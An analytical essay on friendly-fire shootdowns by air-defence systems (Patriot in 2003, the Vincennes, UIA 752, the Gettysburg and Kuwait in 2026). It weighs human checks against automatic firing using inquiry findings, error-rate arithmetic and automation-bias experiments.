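John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer ran the battle. That was reasonable at the edge of space, where almost any incoming object would be a warhead, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft.

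Early studies, in which Hawley took part, suggested that the logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army changed that policy because Scuds left too little time for an operator to take part in each step. After the 1991 war, the Army was confident in automatic fire, although the physicist Theodore Postol told Congress in 1992 that Patriots had missed most of the time. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. By 2002, as Kahn and colleagues note, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

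### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado strike aircraft, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named the two men killed as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

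The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Royal Air Force board of inquiry considered the classification criteria far too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, rather than just those Iraq was known to have, and a jet descending toward its own base met them.

A working IFF reply would still have saved the aircraft. The ground crew had tested the aircraft's encrypted system, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. The most likely cause of this failure was a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, could have served as a backup, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from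 the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British report calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself.

It is unclear from the accounts which firing mode was in use. The British report describes a crew that had to decide whether to engage and then launched, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues also write that a person confirmed the shot in some of the 2003 incidents. But *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes Patriot as engaging ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, monitored by operators, in both wars with Iraq.

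Accounts of how long the crew had to decide differ even more. The British board put it at about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, which would include the interceptor's flight. The difference affects how much blame the crew's training deserves. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The crew had little chance to wait if they had only ten seconds, rather than a minute, to decide.

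McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, analysed the shootdown using a method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The method is used to find dangerous interactions between parts of a system, including parts that work as intended. The Tornado's pilot followed the published speed and height for returning aircraft, the software applied its criteria, and the Patriot crew obeyed its rules of engagement. But the planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for where the Patriots were. There was a procedure for flying with a broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew did not know that theirs was broken. Repairing the transponder would have saved this aircraft, but the software's broad criteria would still have been a danger to the next aircraft with a broken one.

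### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. The battery's radar had locked on to the jet, and the pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot apparently mistook the Patriot for an Iraqi system. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch, but a radar can track an aircraft that the computer has not classified as hostile.

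StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) gives a different version, in which the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the battery in automatic mode, and the software apparently recognised the F-16's IFF reply and held fire. If so, IFF worked and the software identified the jet correctly, even though the pilot had misidentified the battery. This version is doubtful because a reporter who was with a Patriot unit recalled, in an account collected by the AI Incident Database, that the soldiers mistook the F-16's strike for mortar fire. Neither version establishes how the computer had classified the jet or how long the crew had to react.

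Before the last shootdown, Army commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. They wanted a second check before any launch. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk past Karbala, in central Iraq. According to US Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile and the battalion's command centre accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The two reports made everyone more confident, and two Patriot missiles destroyed the jet flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI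 (2003) reported that White had named Patriots among his main worries in his last e-mail home.

Hawley's account differs on two points. He writes that the "missile" was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, with no object at that position. One of the interceptors turned on its seeker as it approached, searched for a missile and detected White's jet nearby. He also writes that the launch was unintended. The tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

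If Hawley is right, a working transponder on White's aircraft might not have helped, because the track did not correspond to a real aircraft that could answer a query. Central Command's summary gives no decision time, but it says the staff had to launch quickly and broke the proper procedure for making launchers ready, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report republished by NBC News Clone. White saw the launches and had less than ten seconds to evade.

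The second battery's report was weaker evidence than the crews assumed, and may have added little to the first. If two radars each report a false missile once in a thousand cases, independently of each other, both will be wrong together once in a million. But two radars of the same type, running the same software and exposed to the same interference, may fail together almost as often as one fails alone.

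An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army had trained it to do. Central Command announced that nobody would face disciplinary action.

### Why a tiny error rate produced 18%

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and identified three main shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents in its unclassified summary. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile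 attack, but Iraq launched few missiles and many coalition aircraft were flying.

The board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by one aircraft) and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days. That is nearly 4,600 friendly flights for every hostile missile, which the board rounded to 4,000. About 60 Patriot units were operating, so they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

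Suppose Patriot wrongly engages each of F friendly flights with probability e and correctly engages H hostile missiles. The expected number of wrong engagements is Fe, and their share of all engagements is about Fe / (Fe + H). With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, the share changes with e as follows.

| Chance of wrongly engaging a friendly flight | Expected wrong engagements | Share of all engagements |
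|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

Patriot's actual record was two friendly-fire shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the war, two of which destroyed friendly jets. Hawley reported this 18% rate in 2007 and called it unacceptable. The figure excludes the F-16 incident because no Patriot fired.

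A pilot planning a flight wants to know the chance that a Patriot will shoot at him, which was about one in 20,500. The 18% is more useful to an operator whose screen shows a target ready to engage and who needs to know how likely it is to be a friend. That figure is rough because it comes from only 11 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

In a heavier attack, the same error rate would have made wrong shots a much smaller share of the total. If Patriot had correctly engaged 900 missiles instead of nine, two wrong shots would have made up 0.2% of all engagements. How much a crew trusts the system should therefore depend on the proportion of hostile objects in the sky, which can change within hours while the software stays the same. A missing IFF reply is also weak evidence that an object is hostile. If Mode 4 had failed on 1% of flights (the true rate is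 not public), 410 friendly flights would have given no valid reply, compared with nine missiles.

Patriot's computers probably misclassified friendly aircraft much more often than the batteries shot them down. Robert Riggs, a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, told CBS-11 News (2004) that friendly aircraft had appeared on its radar as incoming missiles. Sometimes the system corrected itself. In other cases the operators must have held fire, so human judgement may have prevented more shootdowns than the official figures suggest. Judging how much the crews helped would require a count of these near misses, and nobody has published one.

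### An undertrained crew as an automatic system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question did not surprise Hawley, who had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army's reliance on automatic mode would lead to trouble. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened in that paper.

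His central claim is that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone has to press a button. An approval step prevents a wrong shot only if the crew rejects it. If the computer proposes a false target and the crew catches the mistake with probability c, the shot goes ahead with probability 1 − c. When the crew accepts every recommendation, c is zero, so the approval step only delays the shot and semi-automatic mode has the same outcome as automatic mode.

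Hawley gives reasons to think c was low. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army placed inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in fixed routines. Hawley summarizes its culture as reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system "without question". The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

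The British board said the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had trained on generic threats, but not on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. It still described the crew as fully trained, which seems to contradict Hawley, but a crew can pass all the Army's tests without having practiced questioning what its screen shows.

Longer training alone might not have solved the problem. Hawley thinks people are bad at monitoring even when they know their equipment. Nobody stays fully alert for hours while nothing happens, and each uneventful day makes checking seem less necessary. Operators who no longer identify tracks by hand also lose track of who is flying where, and have to work it out again in the last minute. Their skills decline because the machine does the routine work they would have practised on. Automation also adds components that operators have to monitor.

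Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a "Catch-22" in automation. Engineers automate a task because they think a computer will do it better than a person, then leave a person in charge of noticing when the computer is wrong. Under the paper's test for what the Army calls positive human control, each decision to shoot or hold fire must come from conscious reasoning, not from going along with a recommendation. Hawley wrote in 2017 that, in practice, officials treated the requirement as met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

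Hawley had unusual access, including to classified inquiries, and made his prediction 11 years before the shootdowns. But his evidence is a case study of failures, assembled mostly afterwards, with no comparison group of well-trained Patriot crews in the same airspace. The better-supported part of his argument is that the Patriot crews that shot down the Tornado and F/A-18 did not act as an independent check. It is less clear whether any crew could be trained to do so in the time available during an engagement, and Hawley writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of job.

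### What the Army tried

After White's death the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. In his view the order took Patriot out of the war, and only luck prevented a disaster, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

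The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode 4 and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. In extracts from its classified report, the board called for training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises".

The Army's main technical response was a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6, which it tested in 2006 together with a new Fire Coordination Center. The centre would move firing decisions from the two people in the battery's van, who had a narrow view, to a better-informed team at battalion headquarters. The Army modelled it on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. During the test, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire engagements, and the faults that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". The trainers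 had completed their scheduled events without bringing the crews up to standard, and the testers rewrote parts of the scenario to work around the crews' weaknesses.

The test could not separate poor design from poor preparation, so the result does not show that the Fire Coordination Center was a bad idea. The Army's evaluators concluded that current training did not fully prepare operators to use the new software. Hawley reported in 2007 that the request to release it nonetheless mostly ignored the human problems, and he identified a bureaucratic reason. When a test exposes a hardware fault, the programme manager has to submit a plan to correct it before the Army releases the equipment. The evaluators could report a training fault to the commands responsible, but could not require a plan from them.

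By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight to the chain of decisions, and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and its personnel system still reassigned operators before they became experts. In tests of later software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

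### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems offer nearly the same range of settings, from manual identification to automatic fire. The Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the automatic mode, while the Navy left identification on Aegis mainly to its sailors and taught them that the equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can introduce or reduce automation bias without changing the machine.

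The comparison is useful but does not prove that Navy practice is safer. A cruiser on the open sea usually has fewer friendly aircraft overhead than a Patriot battery had in Iraq, and the calculation above shows how much that matters. Patriot crews also had less time to respond to ballistic missiles than a ship's crew has for most threats. A larger team did not stop the USS Gettysburg from firing at two US F/A-18s in December 2024, although Task & Purpose reported that Navy investigators found action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's arrangement is still more promising, provided that team members have independent information. That condition matters because three groups of soldiers all shared one mistake in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18.

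### The case that Patriot succeeded

The Defense Science Board criticised the shootdowns but judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of the engagements as definite successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, but they had a short range, and crews had to stop them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

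The Army went further than the board and claimed a perfect record, with U.S. Army history listing nine confirmed warhead kills out of nine. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), called the claim "at best, a wild twisting of the facts", since the Army's own report recorded 23 Iraqi launches. Not all of the other launches count against Patriot. A military spokeswoman told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*) that crews had left six missiles alone because of where they were going to land.

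Automatic support may well have saved more lives than it took, even if most of the nine intercepted missiles would have missed anything important. The one Scud that got through at Dhahran killed 28 people, more than nine times as many as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Hawley thinks that defending against a large ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation, and he warns that a defence can also fail because operators distrust the machine too much.

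But the interceptions justify only the part of the system that engaged ballistic missiles. Of the 11 American engagements, ten were against tracks that the computer had classed as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were correct. The other was against the Tornado, which had been mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. The self-defence rule for anti-radiation missiles therefore contributed nothing to the nine successes, and the anti-radiation missile that did hit a Patriot radar came from the American F-16. If the Army had limited that rule to missiles Iraq was known to possess, as the British board wanted, it could still have made all nine interceptions and probably would not have shot down the Tornado.

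## People as the check: four mistaken shootdowns and the experiments

The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted their computers' mistakes. People can also make mistakes when the computer is right, or when nobody has told them that part of it is broken. Both happened among the four shootdowns described here. Two of the shootdowns destroyed airliners and killed 466 people. The other two destroyed four American jets, but all eight crew members ejected and survived.

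People who want to remove humans from the firing decision can cite these cases, and so can people who blame bad screens and poor training. Which side a case favours depends on whether the false information arose before it reached the computer, inside the computer, or between the screen and the captain.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, so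 it could compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew reported.

According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily, was flying at about 380 knots near the end, and answered IFF queries only with a civilian code. But the captain, Will Rogers, heard that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending toward his ship and gaining speed. A sailor had labeled it an F-14 after seeing a military IFF reply on his console. Fogarty's team concluded that he had probably left the console's query window over the airport instead of moving it with the Airbus, and so picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew also had an airline timetable but failed to match it to the Airbus, which had left 27 minutes late.

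Once the crew thought the aircraft was a fighter, some of them reported a descent that the tapes do not show. Fogarty blamed stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data. Kahn and colleagues add that intelligence had warned of an Iranian assault that weekend. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma, in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001), discuss a more technical cause. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had each given the Airbus a track number. The network kept the frigate's number for the Airbus and reassigned the cruiser's to a distant American jet that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have received accurate data about that jet instead of the Airbus.

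The displays made either mistake hard to notice. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, a sailor had to read its altitude from a small display, remember it and compare it with the next reading, all while the ship was turning hard in a gun battle.

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. That is far longer than the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues allowed for a manual decision. The captain of the Sides, who was following the same aircraft with less advanced equipment, correctly judged it harmless, partly because it was giving off no fighter radar signals.

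The tapes indicate that Aegis correctly recorded the Airbus's climb and civilian code. This is a narrower claim than Kahn and colleagues make when they write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian. A military aircraft can also send a civilian code, so the crew had to decide what the climb and the code meant together. In automatic mode, Aegis might still have shot down the Airbus, depending on its firing rule. A rule with a minimum speed of 500 knots, like the Navy's published sample, would have excluded the Airbus, which was flying at 380. Under a rule covering any unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran, Aegis would have shot it down, perhaps sooner than the crew did.

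A much smaller piece of automation, an arrow beside each track showing whether it was climbing or descending, would very probably have helped. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, its air defences were on alert for retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace. A unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off for Kyiv, and all 176 people aboard died. The fullest account of the unit's actions is the final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board (2021). Like Fogarty's report, it was produced by the state that fired, but outsiders had far less opportunity to test it.

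The board found that the crew had moved its launcher, a vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles, without realigning it to north. Every direction on the operator's screen was wrong by about 105 degrees. The Boeing was southeast of the launcher and flying northwest, as departures from Tehran's main airport do, but it appeared in the southwest, heading toward the capital. A bearing error of θ shifts the apparent position of an object at distance r by 2r sin(θ/2), so an airliner 10 km away would have appeared about 16 km from its true position. The error did not affect the readings for distance, height or speed, which were still consistent with an object climbing at the speed of an airliner.

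The operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile. He tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules forbade him to fire without the centre's approval, but he fired anyway, and again about half a minute later. By the board's timeline, he had less than a minute between detecting the aircraft and launching the first missile. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, had said soon after the crash that the operator had ten seconds.

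Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, appointed a forensic team that reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. The team held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible, who had let airliners keep flying through a zone where they expected an attack and had not prepared their missile crews for civilian traffic.

A computer in the operator's place would have received the same false bearing from the misaligned radar, and a rule against fast objects approaching Tehran might well have made it fire. Two other kinds of automation would have been more useful. Software could have compared each airliner's position on the radar with the position the airliner was broadcasting, which would have revealed the radar's 105-degree error at the first departure of the morning. An electronic lock could also have prevented a launch until the centre approved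 it. Such a lock enforces a human decision instead of delegating it to a machine, but an enemy could have disarmed the battery by jamming the radio link.

### The USS Gettysburg

The sailors on the Vincennes misread good data, but much of the data on the cruiser USS Gettysburg was bad. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were coming back to land. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reconstructs the event from the Navy's investigation. The first missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft, after both aviators had ejected. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile turn toward them. The pilot switched on his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind.

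The Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. They had some reason to think so, because the Houthis had been firing such missiles and drones at the ships that night, earlier than the crew expected. But investigators found many faults in the equipment that should have corrected the mistake. The ship's IFF sometimes displayed old replies, omitted replies in the newest encrypted mode, or failed to match replies with the tracks that the ships shared. Link 16, the radio network through which aircraft and ships report their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding hours and days. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

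The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing and that a missing reply was therefore weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose that, on all other evidence, an approaching object is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile. A missile never replies. If a working IFF gets no reply from 1% of friendly jets, a missing reply makes the object 99% likely to be a missile. If a faulty IFF gets no reply from 60% of them, the figure is about 63%. A crew that thinks its IFF is working when it is faulty will be far too confident that the object is a missile, even if its reasoning is perfect.

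The people were also badly prepared. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen. Some calls to cease fire were not heard or were ignored. A Navy statement quoted by Janes lists a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group, and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates who keep raising an objection until the captain addresses it. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost his grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

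Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but that by the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to use it. The cruiser's second launch is harder to excuse than the first. News of the first mistake could have prevented another, but nobody got it to the people firing in the roughly one minute between the launches.

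Automatic fire would have had the same problem of missing IFF replies, and a shouted objection would not have stopped it. A speed test might have distinguished a jet slowing down to land from a cruise missile at 1,100 km/h, but it would have missed the slow drones in the raid. The clearest remedy is a system that checks its own IFF and shows the crew how far to trust a missing reply. One Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and one crew, however alert, could hardly have discovered a fleet-wide software problem in the middle of a raid. Another officer said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis.

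### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Least is known about the most recent of the four cases. At 7:03 a.m. Kuwaiti time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. In the first official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones had been attacking at the time. That phrase could refer to a missile battery or a fighter. Jennings (2026) noted in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire’, crews eject* that neither government had said which unit fired.

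A more specific account emerged within two days. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the episode who said ground-based missiles were no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal then cited three people who had seen initial reports and said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not confirm this but found it consistent with the physical evidence. All six crew members survived, and video showed one F-15E falling without its tail fins. Small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind would explain both, and would have given the crews little or no warning.

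In June, three men with their faces obscured said on Iranian state television that they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, from two F-5 jets flying below 50 feet, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports the claim and notes that even the single-Hornet account remained uncorroborated. CENTCOM had mentioned Iranian aircraft, so such a raid is possible, but the men had an obvious reason to exaggerate its effects.

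The investigation that CENTCOM announced in March has not produced a public finding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses based on the March statement and names no pilot, battery or cause. Any judgement about what the shooter saw, or how long he had, is therefore provisional. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites one of the Journal's sources as saying that Kuwaiti radar had detected jets flying toward Kuwaiti forces, who were already on edge. This second-hand remark does not establish whether the radar was on the ground or in the Hornet.

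If the Hornet account is right, the normal checks failed three times in a row. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence first sends an IFF query and, if there is no friendly reply, moves close enough to identify the aircraft by eye. Even an unidentified aircraft, he said, is not a target unless it shows hostile intent. He called the episode "perplexing", since an F-15E is hard to mistake for anything Iran flies. It is not known whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. If they were, a lock that blocked a launch at any aircraft giving a valid friendly reply would have saved all three. Otherwise the lock would have made no difference, and a computer ordered to fire at unidentified aircraft coming from the direction of Iran could have made the same three mistakes.

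The Kuwaitis also had a recent reason to fire early, because crews will be less willing to wait for a second look when a weapon has just got through. On the previous morning an Iranian drone had hit a command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a US Army report, obtained by the Associated Press, which found that radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded. About 20 minutes before the strike, a loudspeaker had told the soldiers that it was safe to leave their bunkers.

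Friendly fire has continued since. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Nobody has yet said whether a person or a machine misidentified the jet.

### What experiments have found

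Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell hostile objects from harmless ones, from response bias, which is how ready the observer is to call something hostile. Fear mostly changes response bias. Suppose an observer catches 84% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. In the standard mathematical model, lowering the observer's threshold by half a standard deviation raises those rates to 93% and 31%. The observer then shoots down more drones and more friendly aircraft without getting better at telling them apart.

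A computer's advice can raise sensitivity, but only if people use it selectively. Kahn and colleagues describe two ways people fail to do so. They may miss something because the machine gave no alert, which is an error of omission, or follow a wrong instruction, which is an error of commission. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct, and gave half of them an automated aid that was usually correct. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students with only the gauges noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% of responses followed it, although the gauges contradicted it.

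People also abandon their own correct judgements. Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments with 558 people, most of them online (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say which kind one of the images was and whether to fire on it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to roughly 50%, which is no better than guessing. A human check of this sort is worse than none, because it makes decisions less accurate while leaving a person formally responsible.

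The largest study used a task closer to air defence. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's. Some then received advice from a human analyst and some from an AI system, and they could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and how the aid's quality was described.

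Public experience of AI has grown so much since this study that far fewer people can now belong to the group that knows nothing about it. If the curve still holds, many who have left that group will now be in the range where over-reliance was most common. But the study surveyed the general public, who had nothing at stake, whereas a missile crew has been selected, has trained together and has often seen its equipment fail. The study is therefore better evidence about whom to train, and how far, than about how often any real crew makes errors.

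The sailors on the Gettysburg lacked information about how reliable their system was. Experiments with combat identification aids, which show a soldier whether a target is friendly, have tested whether such information helps. These aids can confirm a friend who has a working transponder, but they show anyone else as "unknown". In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands had 24 people do a simulated shooting task with aids of different reliability, and told half of them how reliable the aid was. Those who were told adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed. In a follow-up, *Beyond Identity* (2011), Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put the reliability on the screen. People used this information better when it was part of the symbol for the target's identity than when it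 appeared separately.

Telling people why an automated aid makes mistakes can do more harm than telling them how often it does. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to find a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. Students trusted the detector at first, then distrusted even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. Their trust recovered when the researchers explained why the detector might err, even in cases where that trust was unwarranted. An air-defence system that explained its own weaknesses might therefore lead its crew to defer to it more instead of checking it more carefully.

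These participants were mostly students or members of the public, but the Navy tested its own officers after the Vincennes. Researchers in its programme on tactical decisions under stress built an experimental display that showed each track's recent movements and the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. The display had no authority to fire. Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues tested it with eight teams of experienced officers in simulated encounters (*Implications of Decision-Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, 1998). With the display, teams were more aware of the important contacts and spent less time asking one another what was going on. Eight teams is a small sample, and none faced a real missile, but the result supports Fogarty's point about altitude readings.

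### Does human error favour delegation?

Supporters of delegation argue that frightened people distort what they see, break rules and stick to a first impression, while a computer applies the same test to every track. In their view, people are the weak part of the system, so removing them from the firing decision should reduce wrong shots as well as save time. The counterargument is that the errors came from confusing displays, misaligned radars, broken IFF and insufficient training, and that a military which delegates firing will still have all of these problems.

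Each side is right about a different kind of error. If correct data reaches the computer and a person misreads or misreports it, automation can prevent the error by removing that person's role. The Vincennes is therefore stronger evidence for delegation than the reply suggests, because a computer would not have relied on the screen that hid the altitude. The Tehran operator's decision to fire without approval also supports delegation, since a computer would have followed the approval rule if somebody had programmed it in. But if the data is false before it reaches the computer, as with the launcher's alignment and the Gettysburg's IFF, delegation preserves the error and removes whoever might have questioned it. The Kuwait shootdown can't count as evidence for either side until somebody publishes what the Kuwaitis' equipment showed.

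Even where delegating the decision to a computer would remove the human mistake, the computer would need a firing rule, and that rule can be wrong. The fair comparison for Rogers's decision is therefore the rule the Navy would have loaded into Aegis in July 1988, not a perfect computer. The Navy was then expecting an attack from Iran and had lost 37 sailors on the Stark the year before.

The four cases also cannot show how often people fail, because investigators write long reports about shootdowns and seldom about crews that correctly held their fire. The captain of the Sides, for example, appears in the record only because another ship fired. The near misses that an embedded reporter described at a Patriot battery in 2003 suggest that correct decisions not to fire may be common.

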